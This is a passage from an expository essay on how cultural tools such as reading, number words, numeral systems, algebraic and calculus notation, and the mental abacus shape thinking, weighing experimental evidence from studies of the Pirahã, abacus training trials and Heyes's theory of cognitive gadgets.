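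The evidence about reasoning is harder to interpret. In *Literacy predicts performance on a second-order false-belief task*, Gedik, De la Garza and Dabrowska (2026) tested how well 41 illiterate and 35 literate women in Ankara understood what one person believes about another person's beliefs. In one story, a mother has bought her son a puppy but tells him his present is a toy. He finds the puppy without her knowing. The boy's grandmother then asks the mother what he thinks he is getting, and the participant has to predict the mother's reply. The right answer is a toy, because the mother doesn't know he has found the puppy.

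The literate women scored 81 percent and the illiterate women about 20 percent. Reading fluency accounted for 49 percent of the variance in a more detailed score. Once the statistical model included reading, performance on a nonverbal intelligence test and a test of self-control explained no additional variance.

We cannot tell from that 49 percent how much of the difference reading caused. The literate women averaged 17 years of education and the illiterate women less than one. Reading fluency and years of education correlated at 0.92, and when Gedik and colleagues replaced reading with education in their model, the results were much the same. With two groups so far apart, almost anything that distinguished them would have predicted the scores. The researchers accept that they cannot separate the effect of reading from that of schooling.

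The scoring also widened the gap. To earn a point for a story, a woman had to answer the question about beliefs and two simpler questions, including a factual one such as what the mother had bought. The illiterate women got the factual questions right only 46 percent of the time. The researchers suggest this may be because they were not used to pictures with speech bubbles. On the question about beliefs alone, the illiterate women were right 51 percent of the time and the literate women 84 percent. That is still a large difference, but part of the original gap probably came from inexperience with this kind of material.

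In *The association between multilingualism and cognitive function*, Strangmann, Briceño and colleagues (2025) reduced the influence of schooling by studying about 2,550 Indians aged 60 or over who had no more than four years of it. They adjusted for age, sex, years of school, parents' education, household spending and whether people lived in the countryside. Illiterate people still scored lower than literate people, by about 0.5 standard deviations in language, 0.39 in executive function (which included reasoning and attention tests), 0.30 in visuospatial skills and 0.22 in memory.

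This is the best recent evidence for a wider benefit, but it has weaknesses. Participants reported their own literacy. The literate group still had more schooling, an average of 2.3 years against well under one, and people who learned to read in so short a time may have been quicker learners to begin with. Reading may also have led to more demanding work over the following fifty years, which would be a real but indirect benefit of literacy.

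The circumstances that keep a child out of school can affect the brain in other ways, which complicates comparisons of people who can and can't read. The Optimist Daily (2026) notes that the functionally illiterate participants in the research Baycrest described were generally poorer and had lived with more chronic stress, both of which affect brain development. In the 2010 scans, some visual areas seemed to respond more strongly to faces and houses in better readers, but Dehaene and colleagues noticed that the difference was mainly between people from towns and people from the countryside, whether or not they could read.

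A training study could avoid most of these problems, but the ones in India did not measure whether reasoning improved. Skeide and colleagues gave the villagers a pattern-completion test, a common measure of nonverbal reasoning, to check that the groups started out alike. After the course they retested them only on letters and words. The case that reading improves general reasoning still depends on comparisons between people whose lives differed in many other ways, and the Vai study, which came closest to isolating literacy, found no such benefit. The changes in the visual cortex and in how people process language are much better established. They persist when people are not reading, so reading passes the removal test, and its effects on listening and grammar show some transfer to speech.

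## Number words, numerals and algebraic symbols

A number word such as "seven" is a cognitive tool that people carry in their heads, so researchers cannot take it away as they could a notebook. Instead, they have tested people whose language has no such words, and have tested English speakers while keeping them too busy talking to count.

### Matching without counting

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon reported that their language had words for roughly one, two and many. Frank, Everett and colleagues checked this in *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008) by showing speakers spools of thread and asking how many there were. When the researchers started with one spool and added more, everyone called a single spool *hói*. When they started with ten and took spools away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word probably means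 something like "few", and the language seems to have no word for an exact number, even one.

The researchers then asked 14 adults to put out as many balloons as there were spools. In the easiest version, the spools stood in a line and people placed their balloons alongside. In harder versions, the line extended away from the person, or the researchers hid it behind a folder before the person answered. In the hardest version, they dropped the spools one at a time into an opaque cup.

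Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012), in *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, gave the same tasks to 35 English speakers in Boston. While matching the objects, the participants repeated aloud the radio news they heard through headphones. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Arrangement of the spools | Pirahã | English speakers repeating the news |
|---|---|---|
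| Even line, balloons alongside | 96% | 91% |
| Line broken into uneven groups | 89% | 97% |
| Line running away from the person | 43% | 86% |
| Line hidden before the answer | 43% | 84% |
| Dropped one by one into a cup | 33% | 54% |

A person can succeed at the first task by putting one balloon beside each spool, without ever thinking of the total. But they must understand that one extra balloon makes the answer wrong. The Pirahã evidently understood this without a word for "one". They had trouble when they had to keep track of an exact quantity across space or time.

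Their errors suggest that they were estimating. When people estimate, the spread of their answers (the standard deviation) is about the same fraction of the average answer however many objects there are. If that fraction is 0.15, answers typically vary by 0.6 for four objects and by 1.5 for ten. But if someone counts n objects and has a small chance p of skipping each one, the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). This grows more slowly than n, so the fraction falls as the number of objects rises.

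On the cup task, the ratio was flat for both the Pirahã and the English speakers. The English speakers had known how to count since childhood, but when they could not use number words they relied on estimation, an ability that people share with other animals. De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm describe rats that learned to press a lever a set number of times. The number of presses they made varied more as the set number rose.

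To test whether any demanding second task would have had the same effect, Frank and colleagues gave 24 students either a string of consonants or a set of grid positions to remember while they watched dots appear one at a time. The researchers first adjusted both memory tasks for each student until the two interfered equally with an unrelated visual search. Students remembering positions reproduced the number of dots correctly 86 percent of the time, and their errors looked like counting errors. Students remembering consonants were correct 72 percent of the time, and their errors looked like those of estimation.

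Another of their experiments shows that the words matter more during counting than afterwards, because a number is fairly easy to remember once someone has reached it. On the cup task, people who repeated the news only while the spools were going in got 66 percent right, compared with 87 percent for people who repeated it only while putting out their balloons.

The result on the simplest task is less secure. Gordon's Pirahã participants had made mistakes even when matching objects side by side, though the objects were batteries, which may have rolled on the uneven surface. Frank (2012), in *Cross-cultural differences in representations and routines for exact number*, reports that Everett and Madora later found errors on the same task in another village. Everett and Madora suggested that the people who did well in 2008 had benefited from earlier number lessons, although those people showed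 no sign of knowing any number words. According to Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon*, Stanislas Dehaene told a newspaper that he did not believe the 2008 result, and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke raised the possibility of experimental bias.

Some older deaf signers in Nicaragua provide separate evidence. They never learned to count in sign language, although they lived among people who used money and played gambling games. Frank reports that they understood how to match objects side by side but did much worse when the objects appeared only briefly. They also knew that there was an exact answer and that they could not work it out. This makes it more likely that people can have the idea of an exact quantity without number words. It also shows that living among people who count is not enough to enable someone to keep track of exact quantities.

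Brian Butterworth and his colleagues found that Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, languages with few number words in everyday use, did as well on number tasks as English-speaking children. But the English speakers were so young that they answered fewer than half of sums as simple as 3 + 1 correctly. They were not using exact numbers reliably either, so the comparison shows little about what number words do for people who have mastered them.

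Frank and colleagues conclude that number words are a technology for storing and comparing exact quantities, and do not create the concept of an exact quantity. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* gives language a larger role, treating the Pirahã results as a clear case of words improving the ability to recognize quantities above three. Both readings allow that the words bring a new skill, but neither requires that they improve the underlying sense of quantity. The main evidence for such an improvement is that the English speakers' estimates on the cup task were somewhat more precise than those of the Pirahã. Years of mathematics may explain the difference, but so may selection, since many of the English speakers were students at a selective university.

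### Multiplying with Roman and Arabic numerals

Written numerals record a quantity, so nobody has to keep repeating it. They also let people calculate, though historians and psychologists have often argued that Roman numerals made calculation very hard. Multiplying 27 by 43 is a fair test of that claim, because the example is small enough to work through in full.

In Roman numerals 27 is XXVII. The older way of writing 43, without subtraction, is XXXXIII. To multiply them, take each symbol of the first number and multiply it by each symbol of the second:

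- X × XXXXIII gives CCCCXXX, and there are two Xs, so write this twice.
- V × XXXXIII gives LLLLVVV.
- I × XXXXIII gives XXXXIII, and there are two Is, so write this twice.

The result is 35 symbols: eight Cs, four Ls, fourteen Xs, three Vs and six Is. The remaining step is to exchange smaller symbols for larger ones. Five Is make a V, two Vs make an X, five Xs make an L, and so on. Twelve exchanges leave MCLXI, or 1,161.

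To multiply 27 by 43 in Arabic numerals, a person starts with 3 × 7, which is 21, so they write 1 and carry 2. Then 3 × 2 is 6, and the carried 2 makes 8, which gives 81. The same procedure with the 4 gives 108, which is written one place to the left because the 4 stands for 40. Adding 81 and 1,080 gives 1,161.

| | Roman | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Products of single symbols | 35 | 4 |
| Other steps | 12 exchanges | 5 additions |
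| Symbols written, including the answer | 47 | 10 |
| Facts to memorize for any two numbers below 100 | 6 products, 6 exchanges | 36 products, 45 sums |
| Held in mind while working | which symbols are done | which digits are done, and a carried digit |

The count of facts leaves out multiplying by one and anything involving zero. Someone practised in Roman numerals could also shorten the work by treating four Xs as a group. Even so, the Roman method takes about five times as many steps, while the Arabic method requires a pupil to learn nearly seven times as many facts.

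Dirk Schlimm and Hansjörg Neth reached a similar conclusion in *Modeling Ancient and Modern Arithmetic Practices* (2008), after programming procedures for adding and multiplying in both systems and counting the elementary steps. Roman numerals required less memory from the person calculating but many more written operations, which made multiplication longer but still practicable. In *Learning and understanding numeral systems*, Lengnink and Schlimm (2010) take this work to show that the Roman system has no limitations in principle for basic arithmetic.

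People sometimes cite Zhang and Norman for the opposite view. Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, do begin by remarking that 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII, but the comparison they work out is between Arabic and Greek numerals. They divide the multiplication of two digits into five steps. For the 2 in 27 and the 4 in 43, these are:

1. Find the power of ten for each digit. Both are in the tens place, so each has a power of 1.
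2. Add the powers, which gives 2.
3. Find the value of each digit, 2 and 4.
4. Multiply the values, which gives 8.
5. Attach the power, which gives 8 × 10², or 800.

With Arabic numerals, a person can read the powers of ten from the positions of the digits, so steps 1, 2 and 5 use information on the page. Greek numerals used a different letter for each multiple of each power, such as κ for twenty and μ for forty. Nothing in the shape of μ shows that it means four tens, so all five steps depend on memory.

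Roman numerals have an advantage over Arabic ones. XXX shows three tens as three marks, whereas a reader must have learned what the shape "3" means. Zhang and Norman (1995), in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems*, argue that people do a hard sum by combining information in the head with information on the page. A numeral system can move one part of the work to the page and leave another in the head.

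These analyses of procedures do not show how people perform. Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025), in *Learning Number Notations*, tested 204 adults on invented base-three numerals. Half saw a system that worked like additive Roman numerals and half saw one with place value. Without being told the rules, participants saw the first twelve numerals in order sixty times, then judged which of two numerals was larger. The Roman-style group was right 89 percent of the time and the place-value group 81 percent. On numerals they had never seen, the scores were 85 and 76 percent, so most people had worked out the system and not just memorized a sequence. Additive numerals therefore seem slightly easier to learn, but participants only compared numbers and did not multiply them.

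Weiers and colleagues note that no direct evidence survives of how Romans did arithmetic with their numerals. Romans may not have calculated with them at all. World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math* maintains that nobody did, and that people calculated by moving counters on a board and used numerals to record the result. The lines and spaces of the later European board matched the Roman symbols, so two counters on the tens line and one in the fifties space represented LXX. On this account, Arabic numerals were an alternative to Roman numerals and the counting board together, and their advantage was that people could use them both to calculate and to record the result.

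Europe replaced Roman numerals gradually, between about 1200 and 1500. In an interview with CaMP Anthropology, the anthropologist Stephen Chrisomalis attributes their decline to economic and social conditions, including printing and the spread of literacy, and warns against judging the old numerals by how useful they seem today.

### An equation in words and in symbols

Algebra began without symbols. Around 820, in Baghdad, Muhammad ibn Musa al-Khwarizmi wrote a book on solving equations in which everything, including the numbers, was written in words. One problem is to find a square which, together with ten of its roots, equals thirty-nine. Roughly, he halves the number of roots to get five, multiplies this by itself to get twenty-five, and adds thirty-nine to get sixty-four. He then takes the root of sixty-four, which is eight, and subtracts five to get three. The root is three and the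 square is nine.

To explain why this works, al-Khwarizmi drew a square of unknown side and attached a strip five units wide to each of two neighbouring sides. The square and strips together have an area of thirty-nine. Filling in the missing five-by-five corner makes a larger square with an area of sixty-four. Its side is eight, so the original side is three.

Modern symbols give the same solution in a few lines:

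x² + 10x = 39

x² + 10x + 25 = 64

(x + 5)² = 64

x + 5 = 8 or −8

x = 3 or −13

Al-Khwarizmi did not accept negative solutions, so he gave only the first. The symbols have not made this particular problem much easier. They are more useful when the numbers change. With letters in place of 10 and 39, the same steps turn x² + bx = c into

x = −b/2 ± √(b²/4 + c)

Al-Khwarizmi sorted equations into six types and gave each its own rule. The problem "a square and twenty-one equal ten roots" belonged to a different type from the first problem. In symbols it is x² − 10x = −21, and the formula for x² + bx = c solves it with b = −10 and c = −21, giving 7 and 3. Using a single formula required mathematicians to accept negative numbers as well as adopt better notation. François Viète began using letters for known as well as unknown quantities in 1591, but he did not accept negative numbers.

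Each line of the symbolic solution follows from the one above by a rule for manipulating symbols. A student who adds 25 to both sides does not need to picture a square with a missing corner, or even remember what x stands for. The philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead thought this was the main benefit of symbols. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), he wrote that a good notation, by "relieving the brain of all unnecessary work", frees it for harder problems and in effect increases people's mental power, although the gain he describes comes from saving effort rather than from a stronger brain.

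Kenneth Iverson, who designed the programming language APL, quoted Whitehead's remark in his 1979 Turing Award lecture, *Notation as a Tool of Thought*. He said a good notation should make the ideas in a problem easy to express, hide details that do not matter at the moment, be economical, and lend itself to formal proof. It should also be "suggestive", meaning that expressions from one problem should point to useful expressions in another. In APL, the expressions for adding five 2s and multiplying five 2s differ by a single sign. Seeing them side by side suggests that powers are related to multiplication as multiplication is to addition.

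Iverson also wanted notation that a computer could run, so that readers could test an expression as well as study it. A machine can follow the rules because they apply only to the written symbols, and proof assistants depend on this. The drawback is that people can follow the rules without noticing a mistake. Someone who divides both sides of x² = 3x by x gets x = 3 but loses the other solution, x = 0. The rule forbids dividing by zero, and the letter x does not show that its value might be zero.

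### Without pen and paper

People who have learned arithmetic still know the number words, the multiplication table and the procedure when they have no paper, so many adults can slowly work out 27 × 43 in their heads. Nearly everyone would lose track when multiplying two four-digit numbers without paper to hold the intermediate results, though people who have learned to calculate with an imagined abacus may do better.

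Al-Khwarizmi's recipe is easier to keep in mind than the symbols. Its steps give 5, 25, 64, 8 and 3, and besides the latest result, the solver has to remember only the original 5 and, until the third step, the 39. Symbols are more helpful for deriving a rule, because the whole expression stays in view while one part of it changes. A mathematician away from a desk keeps the results of such work and the habit of looking for a common form. These are real gains in the person's knowledge and skill, but the experiments on numerals provide no evidence of a larger working memory.

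### Notation that led to more notation

Exponents are a good example of reinvestment. In 1637 René Descartes popularized writing a³ for aaa. Once a small raised numeral showed the number of factors, mathematicians could ask what a fraction in its place would mean. In a 1676 letter meant for Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, Isaac Newton explained that since algebraists wrote a² and a³, he wrote a^(1/2) for the square root of a. His binomial theorem expands powers of a sum, and he used fractional exponents to state it for roots as well as whole powers. The notation made this step easier but was not necessary, because Nicole Oresme had worked with fractional powers in the fourteenth century using his own signs.

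Leibniz's notation for calculus also led mathematicians to a question they could not yet answer. He wrote dⁿy for the result of applying the operation d to y n times, and in 1695 the Marquis de l'Hôpital asked him what it would mean if n were a half. Leibniz thought the answer would one day be useful, but there was no systematic theory until Joseph Liouville developed one in the 1830s.

People also change notations because their circumstances change. The Oksapmin of Papua New Guinea count along the body, from one hand over the head to the other, using 27 positions. Frank describes Geoffrey Saxe's finding that people with little experience of money could count out the 8 in 8 + 6 but then lost track of how many of the 6 they had added. Trade had given people who handled money more often a reason to improve the system, and they had learned to count the second number separately on the other arm.

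In calculus, Newton marked a rate of change with a dot, as in ẏ, while Leibniz wrote dy/dx. British mathematicians kept the dots through the eighteenth century and fell behind the rest of Europe. Many writers have blamed the dots, and this is the best-known claim about the power of notation.

The chain rule is the usual example of Leibniz's notation working better than Newton's, though it favours Leibniz less than it appears to. If y depends on u and u depends on x, Leibniz's version is dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx, in which du seems to cancel. Newton's rates are ordinary quantities, so he could write ẏ/ẋ = ẏ/u̇ × u̇/ẋ, in which u̇ also cancels. Leibniz had a clearer advantage in integration, because ∫ y dx names the variable, which helps when changing from one variable to another. Newton's dots are also awkward when a quantity depends on several variables, because a dot does not show which of them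 is changing.

The timing fits this narrower advantage. Brook Taylor published his series in 1715 and Colin Maclaurin his treatise on the calculus in 1742, both using Newton's methods, and mathematicians on the Continent read them. British mathematicians fell seriously behind around the middle of the century, as Leonhard Euler and Jean d'Alembert took up problems such as the vibrating string, whose shape depends on both position and time. But Euler and d'Alembert also had advantages unrelated to notation. Academies in Berlin, St Petersburg and Paris supported and published research, while many British mathematicians preferred geometrical arguments to algebraic ones. In *The Development of Newtonian Calculus in Britain, 1700–1800* (1989), the historian Niccolò Guicciardini also found more activity among British mathematicians than accounts of their decline suggest.

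In 1812 Charles Babbage, John Herschel and George Peacock founded the Analytical Society at Cambridge to promote Leibniz's notation. They translated a French textbook in 1816, and Peacock used the notation in the university's examinations the following year. British mathematics recovered over the next few decades, but the students who learned to write dy/dx were also learning French methods from the textbook, so their success cannot show how much the notation contributed.

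## The mental abacus

An abacus shows numbers by place value, as Arabic numerals do, but its user changes a digit by moving beads instead of writing a new one. In Japan, China, India and elsewhere, pupils who practise long enough learn to do sums on an imagined abacus. This technique, the mental abacus, is probably the clearest case of internalization. Schools can assign some pupils to learn it and others not to, so researchers have been able to test it more rigorously than writing or numerals.

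### A sum on the soroban

The soroban, the Japanese abacus, has a horizontal bar across its columns. Each column has one bead above the bar, worth five, and four beads below it, worth one each. A bead counts only when the user has pushed it against the bar, so one column can show any digit from 0 to 9. To add 27 and 48, the user sets 27 on the beads and then adds 48 from left to right.

| Move | Tens column | Ones column | Number shown |
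|---|---|---|---|
| Set 27 | 2 lower beads | upper bead, 2 lower beads | 27 |
| Add 40, as 50 − 10 | upper bead, 1 lower bead | upper bead, 2 lower beads | 67 |
| Start adding 8: take away 2 | upper bead, 1 lower bead | upper bead | 65 |
| Finish adding 8: carry 10 | upper bead, 2 lower beads | upper bead | 75 |

To add 48 to 27, the user starts with the tens column. It has only two lower beads left to push up, too few to add 4, so the user brings down the upper bead, adding fifty, and takes ten away. The ones column shows 7 and has no room for 8 more, so the user takes away 2, the difference between 8 and 10, and adds a ten in the tens column.

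Someone doing this sum on paper has to know that 7 + 8 is 15 and then remember to carry the 1. The abacus user only has to know which pairs of digits make five or ten, and enters the carried ten directly on the beads. Cho and So (2018) point out in *A Feel for Numbers* that a fixed sequence of such moves can solve any arithmetic problem. That makes the procedure easy to drill.

### From beads to an image

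Japanese schools have had to teach the physical abacus since 1926, according to *The Effects of Mental Abacus Expertise on Working Memory* (Lo and Andrews, 2022). Children mostly learn the mental version in private clubs, where they practise for an hour or two up to four times a week.

*A Review of the Effects of Abacus Training on Cognitive Functions* (Wang, 2020) describes the usual course of training. Pupils memorize the rules for moving beads and apply them on a real abacus. After long practice, they put the abacus aside and move their fingers in the air as if the beads were there, and eventually they calculate without moving. The sums get harder, from three one-digit numbers to as many as ten four-digit numbers. Some schools add a step in which children touch or gesture over a printed picture of an abacus.

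Cho and So tested about 180 children aged roughly six to eight at an abacus school in Singapore. Some used a real abacus, and the others calculated mentally with their hands either free or restrained. Beginners did well with the abacus but badly without it, and their finger movements in the air were often wrong. Intermediate pupils moved their fingers accurately and could do the sums mentally, but they did worse with their hands restrained. Advanced pupils scored just as well with their hands restrained as with them free.

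Pupils therefore seem to learn to do without the beads first and the visible movements later. The three levels had different children, though, and struggling pupils may have left before reaching the advanced classes. Even so, the advanced pupils pass the removal test, since they keep the skill without using an abacus or their hands.

### A few columns at a time

Four columns of a soroban have twenty beads, but research on visual attention suggests that people can hold only about three or four separate objects in visual working memory, which stores what things look like and where they are. To find out how anyone could picture so many beads, Frank and Barner (2012), in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, studied children in India who were practised at the technique. The children's accuracy fell once numbers went beyond three or four columns, but extra beads within the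 columns made no difference.

The most likely explanation is that users store each column as a single object and its beads as details of that object. If they stored the beads one by one, 999, which takes fifteen beads, should be much harder to hold in mind than 555, which takes three. On this account, the mental abacus fits into ordinary visual working memory because each column is simple enough to remember as a unit.

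Talking while calculating disrupted the practised children less than it did untrained people. Unlike the English speakers who lost count while repeating the news, abacus users apparently have a second way to represent exact numbers that depends much less on words.

Abacus experts don't seem to see better than other people. Cho and So recount that Frank and Barner's experts were no better than untrained people at estimating the number of dots on a card. *Multi-modal Symbolic Representations of Number* (Barner, Alvarez and colleagues, 2014) summarizes an attention experiment in which people searched for targets placed over pictures of beads. Both experts and untrained people found targets faster on beads that counted towards the number. Only the experts were also faster when a target lay on a zero that affects the value, as in 250, than on one that does not, as in 025. The soroban's design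 suits the way people already direct their attention, and practice adds habits specific to the device.

The image also involves the hands. Many users go on moving their fingers years after they last needed beads, and children's gestures become larger and more precise when the sums are hard. Brooks, Barner and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Gesture in Supporting Mental Representations*, investigated why the gestures help. According to the 2014 summary of this work, blindfolding users or making them keep their hands still had no measurable effect, but interfering with their ability to plan hand movements sharply reduced their performance. The benefit evidently comes from planning the movements, which users need not see or make. The evidence on the most skilled users is mixed, however, because Cho and So cite earlier experiments in which tapping or drumming the fingers did not affect the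 very best.

### Raising a capacity or exploiting it

Abacus experts can remember unusually long strings of digits, probably by placing them on an imagined abacus. Wang cites an experiment in which experts repeated about fifteen digits in order, compared with about seven for other people. A visual or spatial distraction reduced the experts' span more than a verbal one did, while the verbal one reduced other people's span more. But in a related experiment that Lo and Andrews describe, experts were no better than other people at repeating letters backwards.

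Their skill resembles the trick of grouping digits into dates. Fifteen digits still fill far more than three or four columns, so the best experts must get around that limit somehow, perhaps by treating several columns as one.

Studies of such experts can't show whether years of practice enlarge a person's memory, because people with unusual memories may be the ones who become experts. Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016) set out two rival hypotheses in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*. The cognitive transfer hypothesis is that moving imaginary beads trains visual and spatial working memory in general. The cognitive moderation hypothesis is that practice doesn't change that capacity, and the technique works best for children who already have plenty of it.

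The first hypothesis would allow a small feedback loop within one person. As Barner and colleagues note, better spatial memory would help a pupil master the technique further, and the extra practice might then improve the memory again. Under the second hypothesis there is no such loop, and what a pupil can achieve depends partly on their initial spatial memory.

They tested the two hypotheses at a charitable school in Vadodara, India, where most families earned less than $2,000 a year. The trial began in 2010 with 204 children aged five to seven. The researchers randomly assigned 100 children to three hours of abacus lessons a week and 104 to three hours of extra lessons from a standard mathematics textbook. The textbook group was an active control, so extra time on mathematics could not explain a difference between the groups. Both groups also attended the school's ordinary mathematics classes.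 More than 180 children stayed for all three years.

The table gives the results at the end. An effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, and a positive number means the abacus group did better.

| Test after three years | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (researchers' own test) | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| Place value | 0.28 | 0.00 to 0.57 |
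| Calculation (Woodcock–Johnson) | 0.24 | −0.05 to 0.52 |
| Maths fluency (Wechsler) | 0.13 | −0.15 to 0.42 |
| Verbal working memory | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Spatial working memory | 0.05 | −0.24 to 0.34 |
| Mental rotation | −0.06 | −0.34 to 0.23 |
| Reasoning (Raven's matrices) | −0.14 | −0.43 to 0.15 |

An effect of 0.60 would put the average abacus pupil ahead of about 73 percent of the control group. Some of that lead existed at the start, when the abacus group happened to be better at arithmetic. After adjusting for each child's starting point, the abacus group still improved faster on the researchers' own arithmetic test and on the Woodcock–Johnson test, but not reliably on the other two. One teacher gave all the abacus lessons, so the trial can't fully separate the method's effect from the teacher's.

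After three years, both groups had almost the same spatial working memory, the capacity that the technique exercises most. The confidence interval is compatible with a modest benefit but makes a large one unlikely. The abacus pupils had been somewhat ahead in working memory after the first year, but they had spent most of that year using physical beads, and the lead did not last. They also did not become better at judging which of two sets of dots was larger, so their improved arithmetic had not improved their sense of approximate quantity.

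Children's spatial memory at the start predicted who would benefit from abacus training. The researchers divided the children into a lower half, who could remember about 1.9 positions on average, and an upper half, who could remember about 3.7. In the upper half, abacus pupils improved at arithmetic faster than the control group, who had textbook lessons. In the lower half, they did only as well as the control group. Barner and colleagues concluded that the training exploits capacities children already have.

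The trial's finding that memory did not grow rests on a comparison of randomly assigned groups. The evidence that gains depended on starting memory is weaker, because the researchers divided the children by starting memory only after seeing that the training worked, and the difference was barely statistically significant. *Long-term abacus training gains in children* (2024) offers some support from brain scans, reporting that the anatomy and connections of the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, predicted how much children gained. In contrast, *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans* describes an early study by James Stigler and colleagues in which skill depended mainly on practice, not prior ability. But Stigler's pupils had chosen to learn the abacus, and children who found it hard to picture the beads may have been less likely to choose it.

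### One year in an American school

*A One-Year Classroom-Randomized Trial of Mental Abacus Instruction* (Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues, 2018) reports a second trial, in a large public school in the northeastern United States. The researchers randomly assigned 20 first- and second-grade classes either to keep their usual mathematics lessons or to spend three of the five weekly periods on the abacus. They registered their main analyses before collecting the final results, and 164 children provided data.

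After a year the abacus classes showed no sign of an advantage in arithmetic, reasoning or spatial working memory. They gained slightly more in their understanding of place value, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In Vadodara, children with better spatial memory had benefited more. Here only the second-graders' place-value scores showed that pattern, and it was not statistically significant.

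This trial was a weak test of what mastery of the mental abacus can do, because few of the younger children came close to mastering it. By the end of the year, only 21 percent of the first-graders could accurately read a multi-digit number on an abacus. The trial was a better test of claims that brief training improves memory. In one of the studies behind those claims, 18 adults who trained for 90 minutes a day for 20 days did better than 18 untrained adults on a difficult memory task, but not on an easier version. Barner and colleagues argue that if such gains were large and general, they should also have appeared in this longer trial with many more participants.

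### Older pupils and longer training

Some Chinese studies of long training have had more favourable results. *Abacus training is linked to better math and memory skills* (Petrova, 2026) describes one by Fan Liu, Xuelian Ge and colleagues, published in *Learning and Individual Differences*. They tested 441 children in the first five grades of three schools in Qiqihar. About half were in classes with two hours of abacus lessons a week, while the others did ordinary mathematics and reading exercises. The abacus pupils were better at arithmetic in every grade. They also did better on tests of short-term memory and attention, mostly in the fourth and fifth grades.

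The researchers suggest that an effect on memory may take years of practice to appear. But the study compared children of different ages at one time and did not follow the same children as they grew up. The researchers did not assign children to the two kinds of class, and nobody tested them before the lessons began. The older abacus pupils may therefore have had better memories, or better teachers, from the start. Some of the attention tests also required children to find particular digits among hundreds of others, which should be easier for anyone who works with digits every week. The memory tests are more persuasive because one of them required children to repeat a sequence of flashing squares.

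The best evidence that the mental abacus can improve working memory beyond arithmetic comes from a five-year study of 144 Chinese children that Wang describes. The researchers randomly assigned the children to abacus lessons or to extra lessons in standard mathematics. At the end, the abacus group did better on a visual n-back task, in which a person sees a series of items and must say whether each one matches the item a fixed number of places earlier. But like abacus calculation, the n-back task requires a person to keep updating a remembered visual arrangement. Wang accepts that the benefits may be confined to tasks closely related to the training.

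In the same study, the two groups did not differ on Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test of reasoning. An earlier study of 3,185 children found that 34 weeks of abacus training raised scores on that test, but its control group received no extra lessons. Wang thinks the gain may have been a placebo effect, and the five-year result supports this. Other favourable reports have the same problem. Ansah, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial working memory of abacus trained and untrained children*, found that 90 abacus-trained Ghanaian children improved more than a group of 100 untrained children, but the lessons were an extracurricular activity and the study was not a randomized trial.

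In *Dedifferentiation and Transfer in Executive Function and Math Ability*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 142 children from a Chinese project after five years. The abacus group again did better in mathematics and executive function, which here included working memory, resisting automatic responses and switching between rules. The two sets of scores also correlated more strongly in the abacus group (0.86) than in the control group (0.48). Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training had brought the abilities closer together. The correlation could also be higher because calculating with an imagined abacus draws more heavily on executive function than ordinary arithmetic does. The children had taken no mathematics tests before the training, so the study can't show how much of the abacus group's advantage already existed.

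Lo and Andrews studied people who had trained much harder. They compared 79 Japanese experts, most of them about eleven years old with five years of club lessons, with Australian and Japanese university students who had never learned the technique. The experts did better only on tasks that involved arithmetic, including a memory task with sums in it. Since spatial memory normally improves between childhood and adulthood, children who match university students may still be ahead of others their own age. A comparison with untrained eleven-year-olds would be needed to tell whether they are, and whether the clubs improved their memories or attracted children whose memories were already good.

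## Inherited thinking skills and the collective brain

The mental abacus is clearly a product of culture, because children learn it from teachers and most people never learn it. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes believes that culture also produced much more ordinary abilities, including imitation, language and "mindreading" (working out what other people think and feel). She calls these abilities cognitive gadgets, ways of thinking that people inherit through culture rather than genes. If she is right, people were acquiring new ways of thinking from one another long before anyone could write.

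In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) describe a society as a single system that stores, recombines and passes on know-how. They argue that its inventiveness depends less on a few brilliant members than on how many people can learn from one another and how accurately they copy.

### Reading as the model for other abilities

In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) uses reading as her model because it is too recent for its brain mechanisms to have evolved genetically. Children build these mechanisms from general learning abilities as other people teach them to read. Heyes thinks culture has in this way changed the mechanisms of thought, which she calls "mills", as well as the beliefs and techniques people think with, which she calls "grist".

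Heyes accepts that genes provide a "starter kit". Compared with other apes, people are friendlier, have stronger executive functions, such as self-control, and probably learn associations faster. Newborns also turn their heads further to follow three dark blobs arranged like a face than the same blobs upside down. She thinks these modest differences are enough for a child to learn the rest from other people.

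To decide whether genes or culture produced an ability, she asks how much information a child's surroundings provide. If children develop the ability with too little information to learn it, genes must have supplied what was missing. If the ability varies with their opportunities to learn from others, culture is the more likely source.

Imitation is hard for any theory to explain. A boy who copies men walking with their hands behind their backs can see their hands but not his own, so he must match the sight of a posture to the feel of it. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns could copy facial expressions and hand movements, and many psychologists concluded that people are born with a mechanism for this matching. But a large 2016 study tested newborns on 11 gestures and found no evidence that they imitated any of them.

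Heyes thinks children learn to imitate each movement by repeatedly seeing it while making it, as when they watch their own hands. In one of the experiments she cites, adults who did not normally imitate a robot practised making a movement while watching the robot make the same one. After this brief training, they imitated the robot as much as people. In another, people watched someone press a sequence of keys. They could reproduce the sequence with the same fingers in the same positions, but not with their hands crossed or with their thumbs. If they had a general mechanism for matching other people's actions, they should have been able to do both.

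These experiments show that experience can change how adults imitate, but they don't show that experience creates the ability in infants. The newborn study is more direct evidence against the older theory, although an ability can depend on genes and still appear well after birth.

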